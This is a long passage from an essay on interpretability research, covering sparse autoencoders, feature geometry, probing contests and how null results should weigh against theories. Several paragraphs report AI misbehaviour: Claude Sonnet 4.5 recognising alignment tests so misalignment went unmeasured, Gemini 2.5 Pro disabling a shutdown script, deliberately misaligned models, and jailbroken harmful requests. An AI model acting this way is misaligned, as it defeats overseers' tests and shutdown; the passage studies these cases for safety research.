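They also checked whether each feature simply matched a single neuron. For 82% of the features they examined, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. This is some of the best evidence for the hidden-feature picture, because it comes from a large model and compares features with neurons directly. It doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which was the size the researchers chose for their largest dictionary. About 65% of the entries in that dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

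Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that fill gaps between those already known. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. For example, one type of neuron responded to curves at two orientations, and the SAE gave each orientation its own feature.

The split doesn't show why the network had combined the two orientations. Two kinds of curve are similar, so Cammarata's recursive generalization can explain such a neuron about as well as superposition can. Gorton also stopped before layer 4e, so the results aren't direct evidence about the cat-and-car neuron.

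### What the dictionaries miss

The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Supporters of hidden features usually attribute much of this gap to features that the dictionary is too small to include. Templeton and colleagues found, for example, that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them. The model evidently had information about the other boroughs that the dictionary did not include.

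Olah took this possibility seriously and compared the missing features to dark matter. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that a large fraction of the network may be "effectively unobservable". Features for rare things are the hardest to find, because an SAE gains little from giving a dictionary entry to a feature that seldom appears in its training data. Finding most of them might take far more data and computing power than is practical.

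The comparison with dark matter could also mislead. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity, which constrains where it can be and how much of it there is. An SAE's error shows that its dictionary is incomplete, but the missing part may not consist of more features of the same kind.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark examined that error in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, roughly as expected if that half came from ordinary features missing from the dictionary. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones. These results suggest that bigger dictionaries could remove part of the error, but probably not all of it.

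Researchers also disagree about how to measure the damage. They can replace the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse its predictions get. Many papers report this as "loss recovered":

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the error with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the error after setting the activations to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.5 and 11. Zeroing the activations adds 8 points of error, and the SAE recovers 7.5 of them, or 94%, even though the model's predictions are clearly worse than normal. At an error of 3.0, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, and at 3.5 that rises to 33 tokens. The score is high because zeroing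 the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any replacement does better.

A harder test is to measure how much less computing power would train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE in it. Gao and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI for a dictionary with 16 million entries. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Such a model is still capable, so the dictionary must have captured a great deal. But what it missed accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and a clearly weaker model, and safety researchers may care about exactly the abilities that were lost.

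*Towards Monosemanticity* reports 79% loss recovered for its main dictionary, measured against a baseline that removed only the MLP and left attention in place. Zeroing the residual stream is a more drastic baseline, so a higher score against it can represent a worse reconstruction.

### From directions to curved surfaces

The SAE described earlier gives each feature one direction and one number for its strength. This works well for a feature that varies only in how strongly it is present, but much less well for the days of the week, which follow an order that loops from Sunday back to Monday.

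In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. They found the circles by grouping related SAE entries and looking for shapes that don't break down into independent one-dimensional features. They then asked language models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Intervening on the circle changed the answers, which suggests that the models use it to answer such questions.

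*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in activation space. Attention then rotates this curve relative to another that represents the line's width, which lets the model calculate how much room is left. The ordinary dictionary features split the count into pieces, with each feature covering one stretch of the curve. A researcher who looked only at those features would have found many separate detectors for line lengths and might have overlooked the single quantity behind them.

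By 2026, curved shapes were a large part of Goodfire's research. According to the show notes for his interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, still accepts a reduced form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which researchers can read features out of activations with linear tools. He rejects the idea that a model holds a bag of separate concepts, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. He thinks of a model as a mixture of small spaces, only a few of which are in use at a time. The days of the week might have their own space inside a larger one for calendar time.

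This changes how researchers should steer a model. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. The straight line from Monday to Friday passes only 0.22 from the centre, and nothing near the centre represents a day. A researcher who adds half the usual steering vector may therefore push the activation somewhere the model has never used. Balsam says this is why strong steering in an older Goodfire demonstration produced gibberish. Steering along the curve works much better, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and Goodfire has used this method to control the number of blades in a type of protein.

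Goodfire's replacement for the SAE is the block-sparse featurizer. It keeps the requirement that only a few features are active, but each feature gets a short list of numbers instead of one:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i W_i f_i + b_d$$

Here $f_i$ is the list of numbers for one feature, and $W_i$ has one column for each number. In a vision model, different positions in a rabbit feature's space can then represent the ears and the face. Goodfire also recovered a space in which the activation moves back and forth as a wolf walks across a video.

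Each amendment explains cases that the older version could not, and the circle and the line-length curve both passed intervention tests. But each amendment also makes the theory harder to refute. The claim that every feature is one direction rules out a circle, while the claim that features are small spaces of some shape rules out much less unless the researcher says in advance how many dimensions and what shape to expect.

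Even one-dimensional features may not fit into a single dictionary. For example, a network might place 200 countries in a 20-dimensional space according to attributes such as wealth and climate. One part of the network uses the direction for Peru to retrieve "Lima", while another uses the direction for wealth. The activation for Peru is already the sum of its attributes, so a dictionary that adds "Peru" to those attributes counts Peru twice. But if the dictionary contains only countries, the part that uses wealth seems to depend on 200 features, and if it contains only attributes, the part that retrieves "Lima" seems to depend on 20.

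Treating the attributes as the real features, and Peru as just a common combination of them, describes how the network stores Peru but leaves out the part of the network that detects this combination. A researcher would need to know about that part to understand how the network answers questions about capitals. It might be better here to start with the weights, find the separate computations, and see which directions each one reads.

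### Does every computation need a feature?

Finding many features does not show that a network consists of them. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separated two claims that researchers often treated as one. The weak claim is that networks represent some things as directions, and he thought the evidence for it was good. The strong claim, the strong feature hypothesis, is that directions with a specific function are the basic parts of everything the network does, and that each has its own meaning. He thought many researchers worked as if this were true but few had stated it clearly.

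Smith's main objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may reliably bring its queen out early because of how it searches and evaluates moves, although no line of its code contains a rule to do so. Someone who watches it play can correctly describe it as wanting to get its queen out, but will not find that desire by inspecting its parts. Dennett would call such a representation tacit. If a language model's goals were tacit, a search for a "goal" feature could fail even though the model pursued a goal.

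Smith also argues that the strong hypothesis leads to a regress. If a model understands dogs because it has a dog feature, something must explain how that feature comes to be about dogs. Adding another feature to explain this raises the same question again. Smith thinks a direction gets its meaning from how the rest of the network uses it, so researchers should study functions to understand representations, not the reverse.

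Some readers doubted that anyone could test the strong hypothesis, because a network without basic features might look just like one whose features no person can recognise. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the pattern would count against the hypothesis, and he gave the circular features as an example. They are evidence against the version with one direction per feature, but supporters can keep the broader hypothesis by letting a feature have more dimensions. Smith considered this a common way of avoiding the problem.

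Another reply gives a reason to expect features to be directions. When a layer combines several pieces of information and then makes a yes-or-no decision, it helps to keep the pieces in separate spaces, and a flat boundary between "yes" and "no" defines a direction at right angles to it. Smith accepted that such theoretical arguments exist but found examples, such as the bridge feature in Claude, more persuasive. This seems right, since the argument covers only computations of a certain form.

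The best defence is the field's history. Elhage and colleagues gave reasons to expect overlapping directions before anyone had looked for them with SAEs in a language model, and SAEs then found directions that people could interpret. Smith himself called this good science. But he said the strong hypothesis should also predict that a large enough SAE will settle on one true set of features, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. He later thought he should have been bolder and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He was more willing to defend a version in which directions are the network's main internal format and some have no meaning people would recognise.

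Smith's objection applies to neurons as well. A complete and accurate list of what each neuron does would not include a chess program's habits either. If a behaviour depends on the interaction of many parts, labelling a different kind of part will not reveal it.

### Answers to the October essay

Some of the essay's critics raised objections that could be fair even if superposition were wrong and every neuron had one meaning. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts thought the essay did nothing to make the underlying problems easier, and Jacob Hilton worried about the impression it gave the public.

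Neel Nanda came closer to defending the existing picture. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. If he is right about the examples, they support the picture they were supposed to replace. thezvi quotes an observer as saying that many of the most excited reactions came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while researchers who do, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was "fine". This one-word verdict is second-hand, but it is consistent with Nanda's view.

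Supporters of superposition can also question what Cammarata concludes from the coarser neurons in his small image networks. In the toy model, a network short of space overlaps features only when they are sparse and important enough, and otherwise drops the less important ones. A small classifier that ignores the difference between two kinds of car could be dropping a less important feature. The result still counts against the idea that networks overlap features whenever they run short of neurons, which is how many people understood superposition.

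A shortage of space is also hard to avoid in the residual stream. All of GPT-2 XL's neurons add their output to a stream with only 1,600 dimensions, so there are 192 neurons per dimension. Shone and Dunlap found in another model that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If GPT-2 XL's neurons also have stable and mostly distinct meanings, the stream has to hold far more meanings than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Superposition in the stream is therefore compatible with clean neurons, and may even follow from them.

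Balsam, whose company published the essay, expects researchers to need both pictures. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, and would use something like the block-sparse featurizer for the residual stream and, for attention, a method that splits up the weights. The same interview includes a case in which a Goodfire researcher traced a mistake to a single neuron. Models told that one person had drunk four drinks and everyone else eight consistently said that the first person should drive home. The neuron's activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough, and turning it up corrected the answer.

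## The case for judging methods by use instead of by theory

Some researchers want to judge all interpretability methods by testing them on tasks with measurable success, comparing them with the simplest alternatives, and keeping whatever works best. For example, turning up one neuron corrected a model's answer about who should drive home, and anyone can check the repair by asking the question again. That check works whether or not most neurons have one meaning, and however many features overlap in the residual stream. Researchers can also test whether a detector catches harmful requests without sharper instruments, so this work could continue even if the argument about a network's true units lasted for decades.

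SAEs were the obvious method to test. Researchers had mostly judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, because nobody had a list of a model's true features to compare them with. But if the entries in an SAE's dictionary are the concepts a model uses, they should make some practical task easier.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on probing. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes to answer them from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Ordinary probes could use the whole activation, while SAE probes could use only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

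SAE probes could plausibly do better when training data is scarce or messy, because a probe limited to a few meaningful entries is less likely to fit accidents of the sample than one that can draw on thousands of numbers. The team therefore made the tasks hard by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, flipping up to half of the labels, or testing the probes on a different kind of text.

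They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. To avoid picking winners after the fact, they used validation data to select the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, repeated the selection with SAE probes added, and compared the two selections on test data. The difference measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs. With plenty of data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, there was no average gain. The flipped labels made validation data unreliable, so in that setting they compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary one and again found no benefit.

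SAE probes often did worse on new kinds of text. One dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French translations of the test sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it never activated on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that pooled information from the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to pool information, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with a weak baseline.

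### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar contest on a safety problem, detecting users who ask a model for help with something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Lewis Smith, the first author, had previously questioned the strong feature hypothesis. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. They made other requests harmless by wrapping them in an innocent task, such as counting the words in the text. The final test used different datasets, with jailbreaks and wrappers absent from the probes' training data.

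An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE entry could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 entries could fit them but did distinctly worse on the new data, where the team had expected them to do especially well. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on the new data. The part of the activation missing from the reconstruction seems to have held information that mattered mainly when conditions changed.

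The team then stopped prioritizing basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result justified the decision. They noted that other groups had reported similar failures at steering and at making models forget dangerous knowledge, and argued that after so much investment, a convincing success should have been easier to find. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reported that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, but this success came with lower scores on general benchmarks.

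### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025 the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda drew on this experience to advise the field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and said most existing methods struggled with large models working through long tasks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said more bluntly that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

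Under the new approach, a researcher starts with a goal that would matter for the safety of advanced AI, which the team calls a North Star. The goal usually concerns future models, so she picks a proxy task that she can measure on present ones. Success on a good proxy would convince her that she had moved closer to the goal. Good proxies include uncovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Lowering SAE reconstruction error doesn't qualify, because nobody can say what a given reduction would let anyone do.

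She then tries simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops a new one only if they fail. She may also explore out of curiosity, but the team recommends a time limit, often two weeks. After that, she should show that her findings help with some task.

The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. In the company's existing alignment tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector representing the idea of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat simple steering at this, although people had worked on them partly hoping to find cleaner directions.

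Nanda's team admits that the vector might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. They doubt that this happened. Still, the meaning of the 8% depends on what the vector represents, and the programme was supposed to let researchers put off that kind of question.

Sometimes the best method does not require looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when told that it would shut down before finishing a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

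### Results from 2026

Google has put probes into production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). This simple method has therefore passed one of the most practical tests a method can face.

Natural language autoencoders, a newer and more elaborate method, have also done well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed them, gave them to AI agents to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the model's training data. Succeeding without the data makes the result more impressive because, as Sam Marks of Anthropic acknowledged, simply searching the training data had been a strong competitor in an earlier version of this exercise.

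The tool also helped with a real audit. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

But the descriptions can contain false statements, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that a reader can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts the reader wants to monitor. In the Russian case, the researchers checked the training data and found the faulty examples. There may be no comparable data to check a description of a hidden motive against.

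### A useful method can be wrong about the network

Marks thought that his colleagues at Google had read too much into the probing results. He expected that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, and some algebra shows why. If the SAE is perfect, an activation $x$ is exactly the sum of the dictionary directions $d_i$ in the amounts $f_i$, plus a constant $b_d$. A linear probe with weights $w$ then computes

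$$w \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_d$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ on the activations is already a probe on the dictionary entries, with a weight of $w \cdot d_i$ on each. The SAE probe differs mainly in that it can use only a few entries. This restriction helps if a few of the model's concepts determine the answer, and hurts if hundreds of them each contribute a little. The labellers' idea of "harmful intent" could easily depend on hundreds.

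Smith and colleagues listed this as a possible explanation, along with the simpler one that their SAEs were not good enough, and could not tell which was right. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. One of the Google authors replied to Marks that the gap looks bad for SAEs either way, because they failed at a task people care about. That answer is enough for someone building a detector, but it doesn't settle whether networks contain hidden features, because they still could if the first explanation is right.

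A more direct test uses a system whose features are already known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built a synthetic system of this kind and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of its true features. This is evidence that SAE dictionaries don't accurately describe a system's features, whether or not they are useful. However, a synthetic system may differ from a language model in ways that matter.

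Methods can also succeed for the wrong reason. In Google's first version of the harmful-intent data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team noticed because one of the best-performing SAE entries seemed to respond to them. In one of the 113 datasets, an entry distinguished AI text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

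These discoveries are the best practical argument for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same kind of flaw with ordinary probes, but only after they had learned from the SAE what to look for. The discoveries also helped Google's linear probe, because the team removed the clues from the probe's training data before the contest.

Testing on new kinds of data, as both groups did, catches a false clue only if the new data lack it. A researcher also can't rely on whether a feature is easy to understand. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang et al., 2026) compared how interpretable SAE features were with how well they steered a model. Among the features that seemed most likely to steer well, the correlation was about zero and sometimes negative. A practical test can therefore help a researcher decide which method to pursue without settling which theory to accept.

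### Questions that need a complete account

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model contains any mechanism that would make it lie to its overseers. It can test a lie detector on known lies, but the score won't show whether the detector catches lies from a mechanism that nobody thought to test. The pragmatists themselves describe a similar case, in which a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, and that it is hard to name a pragmatic equivalent.

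Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working on later models without warning.

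One pragmatist answered in the comments that a complete account is unattainable because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. To be certain of the answer to even one question, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. This is also hard in practice, because when a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate. If ambitious researchers settle for strong but incomplete evidence, the commenter saw little reason to call their work anything other than pragmatic.

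Gao grants some of this, saying that every existing technique scores exactly zero by the strictest measures researchers have devised. So neither side can give the company its guarantee now, but its question is still reasonable, and a good score from a detector should not be taken as an answer to it. If Cammarata is right that a whole network may be easier to understand than its deceptive parts, the pragmatists have given up on an answer too soon.

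### Tasks chosen for today's tools

A method that takes ten years to mature will probably perform worse than a linear probe in its second year. If researchers fund only the methods that perform best at the time, they may never build the instruments needed to form a correct picture of a network's internals.

A pragmatist could say that researchers would have lost little by dropping single neurons in 2023 and returning to them in 2026. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret hardly any of GPT-2 XL's neurons, so a practical test that year would have given researchers good reason to drop them. The far higher share he reported for the same network in 2026, if it holds up, is due to better tools. Those tools rely on language models that companies were improving whether or not anyone was studying neurons.

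Gao's own example is harder to answer in this way. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had over 1,500 channels in total (64 each). Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to have sparse connections. The smaller circuits are still progress, and they came from pursuing full understanding for its own sake.

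Such work has sometimes proved useful later. Chris Potts points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another family of language models. But a list of successes can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the research that never proved useful.

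Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but its members disagree about how large a part. They think researchers already choose curiosity-driven work more often than its value warrants, because they enjoy it. They also welcome complex new methods, as long as these eventually beat simple ones at something.

Their strongest evidence comes from their own work on SAEs. They say that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the field learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, because researchers were mostly improving reconstruction scores. The team learned much more when SAEs failed on practical tasks. This is a good reason to test an ambitious method early, but a weaker reason to abandon it when it fails. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new architectures, needs a time limit longer than two weeks.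 Developing better instruments for looking inside networks may need one too.

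## When a failed search counts against a theory

Until 2026, researchers had a reason to think that the cat-and-car neuron did not detect a feature that cats and cars share. *What are polysemantic neurons*, a LessWrong post, uses sleekness as an example. If the neuron detected sleekness, some of the images that strongly activate it should show other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. Researchers who generated images that strongly activated the neuron found only cats and cars, and concluded that it detected two unrelated features.

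The failed search is good evidence against sleekness as the property that cats and cars share, but much weaker evidence against their sharing any property at all, because nobody had thought to look for other properties, such as a V shape.

### What else could explain the failure

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a physical theory alone. A theory $T$ predicts an observation $O$ only with the help of auxiliary assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$, about the instruments and the conditions of the experiment, for instance:

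$$(T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

If $O$ doesn't happen, at least one item in the brackets is false, but logic doesn't determine which. Dotan and Milli (2020) give Newtonian physics as an example in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. The laws of motion need auxiliary assumptions about how to measure mass and velocity and how much error to allow. When a prediction fails, a physicist can keep the laws and "always blame the instruments".

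Interpretability researchers can rarely blame a failed search on noisy measurements, since they can read a network's numbers exactly. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that features are usually not the neurons or weights themselves, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. The doubtful assumptions are mostly about how to interpret the numbers.

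A researcher who fails to find a single meaning for a neuron, and concludes that it has none, is assuming at least the following:

- The software runs the intended network. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton checked a public copy of the network against the original and found that the conversion had slightly altered one layer, which changed the model's behaviour significantly.
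- The inputs include cases that would reveal the meaning.
- The tool displays the right context and range of activations, and keeps the neuron's positive and negative activations apart. The tool that misread the Titanic neuron failed on this point.
- The meaning lies in what activates the neuron. The "John" neuron in Llama looks arbitrary until someone checks what it adds to the output.
- Whoever writes the description would recognise the meaning, unlike the observer who has never heard of entropy. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises automated methods for writing a description in one attempt, without testing it on the neuron and revising it.
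- The rule for counting meanings is a good one, so that nobody counts a pedestrian gate and a vehicle gate as two concepts when the network treats them as one.

To generalize from one neuron to neural networks, the researcher must also assume that this network learned well enough to be a fair example.

Researchers can narrow down which assumption is at fault by changing one and holding the others fixed. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, William Mayner did this for a method that splits a network's weights into small pieces and then groups the pieces into mechanisms. He kept the models and the splitting step the same and varied only the measure of which pieces belong together. He had predicted that a measure called Fisher cosine would recover the known mechanisms better than a measure of which pieces matter on the same inputs. It did worse,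 and since only the measure had changed, he had good reason to blame Fisher cosine.

### How much a null result should lower confidence

A null result can't refute a theory by logic alone, as Duhem's argument shows, but it can make the theory less probable. How much less probable depends on the instrument's sensitivity, the chance that it finds the structure when the structure is there.

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a neuron has a single meaning, and let $s$ be the sensitivity of the search. Assume for now that the search never reports a single meaning where there is none. A null result then has probability $1-s$ if the theory is true and probability 1 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the theory after a null result is

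$$P(T \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the researcher starts undecided, with $p = 0.5$. If the search would find a real meaning only 10% of the time, the result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.95} \approx 0.47$$

If it would find one 90% of the time, the result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx 0.09$$

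With the poor instrument, the researcher should stay almost undecided. With the good one, she should mostly give up on the single meaning.

Repeating a weak search adds evidence slowly. Each independent failure multiplies the odds on the theory by $1-s$, so it takes about 22 failures at 10% sensitivity to match one failure at 90%. Repeating searches that share a blind spot adds even less, because they aren't independent. Head Topics mentions that Cammarata spent thousands of hours on InceptionV1 before he saw the V. Those hours were poor evidence against a shared shape, because he hadn't been looking for one.

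The formula also needs a correction if the search sometimes finds meanings that aren't there. If this happens with probability $f$, a null result multiplies the odds by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. When $s$ and $f$ are equal, the odds stay the same whatever the search finds.

Researchers usually don't know their tool's sensitivity. Suppose the undecided researcher thinks her tool is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 90% or 10%. On average it misses half of the real meanings, so a null result lowers her confidence in the theory from 0.5 to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. It also lowers her confidence that the tool's sensitivity is 90%, from 0.5 to 0.37. Now suppose a colleague has the same doubts about the tool but starts with a confidence of 0.9 in the theory. After the same null result, his confidence in the theory is still 0.82, while his confidence that the sensitivity is 90% has dropped to 0.17. Neither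 has made a mistake, but she now seriously doubts the theory and he mostly blames the tool. Measuring the tool's sensitivity would bring their views together faster than collecting more null results of unknown quality.

### Measuring sensitivity on known cases

To measure a tool's sensitivity, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests a tool this way, on a mechanism that earlier work had explained.

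Two results described earlier can serve as rough estimates of how often sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a feature that exists. In a synthetic system built by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs recovered 9% of the true features. At that sensitivity, failing to find a feature would lower the probability that it exists only from 0.5 to 0.48. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had features for about 60% of the London boroughs that the model could name. If the model had a feature for each of those boroughs, the sensitivity would be about 60%, and failing to find a feature would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.29.

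The estimates differ so much partly because sensitivity depends on what the researcher is looking for as well as on the tool. London boroughs appear often in ordinary text, but a plan to deceive an overseer may hardly ever appear in the data used to train the SAE. A researcher who finds no feature for such a plan can't rely on the sensitivity estimate for boroughs.

Cammarata now judges from his sample that about 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The tools available in 2023 could interpret 1.7% of them. If he is right, those tools found at most roughly one in 40 of the neurons' main meanings. Failing to interpret a neuron in 2023 would then have been almost no evidence against its having a single meaning, and would have lowered the probability that it had one from 0.5 to 0.49.

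But this calculation treats the disputed 2026 judgments as correct, and the two figures are based on different criteria. thezvi similarly objects to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% that Cammarata estimated for a newer model. A fairer measurement would use units built to have known meanings. Researchers could build one unit that detects V shapes and another that adds the outputs of a cat detector and a car detector, then count how often people can tell which is which from the usual images.

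### When a theory deserves protection

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory from bad results. Even the best theories, he wrote, start out in an "ocean of anomalies", and a rule of dropping every theory that fails a test would eliminate them all. He therefore judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) describes a programme as having a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change whenever a result goes against the programme.

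Researchers in any programme will change its protective belt, so Lakatos judged programmes by what those changes achieved. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its changes only explain failures after they have happened.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a failing research programme. His critic Paul Feyerabend asked why its members shouldn't "wait a bit longer", since it might always recover. Maxwell (2005), in *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, objects that the method lets scientists choose between two programmes only long after the event, once one has proved vastly superior. Lakatos more or less admitted this when he borrowed Hegel's line that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk, meaning that understanding comes only in hindsight.

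Branahl proposes adding a neutral category for stagnant programmes, where outside obstacles prevent any decisive experiment and a verdict would be unfair. He has parts of fundamental physics in mind. Interpretability researchers can't easily use this excuse, because they can run as many experiments on an open model as they can afford.

Dotan and Milli describe how researchers who commit to an approach also tend to adopt standards that suit it, a problem that hindsight may not cure. After a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, the field turned to deep learning and to tests with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Similarly, SAE developers spent a long time improving the scores that SAE training optimises. Researchers can therefore make steady progress by their own measure while learning little about whether the core of their programme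 is true. A new prediction is more convincing if supporters of the rival programme agree beforehand that it is a fair test.

### Working on a theory without believing it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in the 1970s that researchers can choose a project without waiting for hindsight to show which theory is better. He distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as the best supported one available, and pursuing it, which means working on it to see how far it goes. A young theory that is solving problems quickly can be worth pursuing even when an older rival has the better overall record.

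Some of the disagreement over Cammarata's essay depends on whether readers are being asked to pursue the theory or accept it. He calls it a working hypothesis, which is a request to pursue it, but the title *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents it as something to accept. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts calls the essay little more than a hunch. That is a serious objection to accepting the theory but a weak one to pursuing it, since plenty of good research starts from a hunch. Similarly, the superposition results of 2022 and 2023 were a good reason to train SAEs on larger models, but not to assume in every later paper that studying single neurons was hopeless.

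Accepting a theory requires a stricter standard. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that a false claim would probably have failed it. By this standard, a failed search counts against a structure only if the search was sensitive enough that it would probably have found the structure if it existed.

The companion paper to Cammarata's essay contains an easy test and a harder one. In the easy one, Tigges and colleagues had a judge model compare passages with random text, and it was right 95% of the time. Suppose a neuron responds to one clause in rental contracts but is described only as "legal documents". The judge would still do well because most random text isn't legal, so this isn't a severe test of whether the descriptions are precise.

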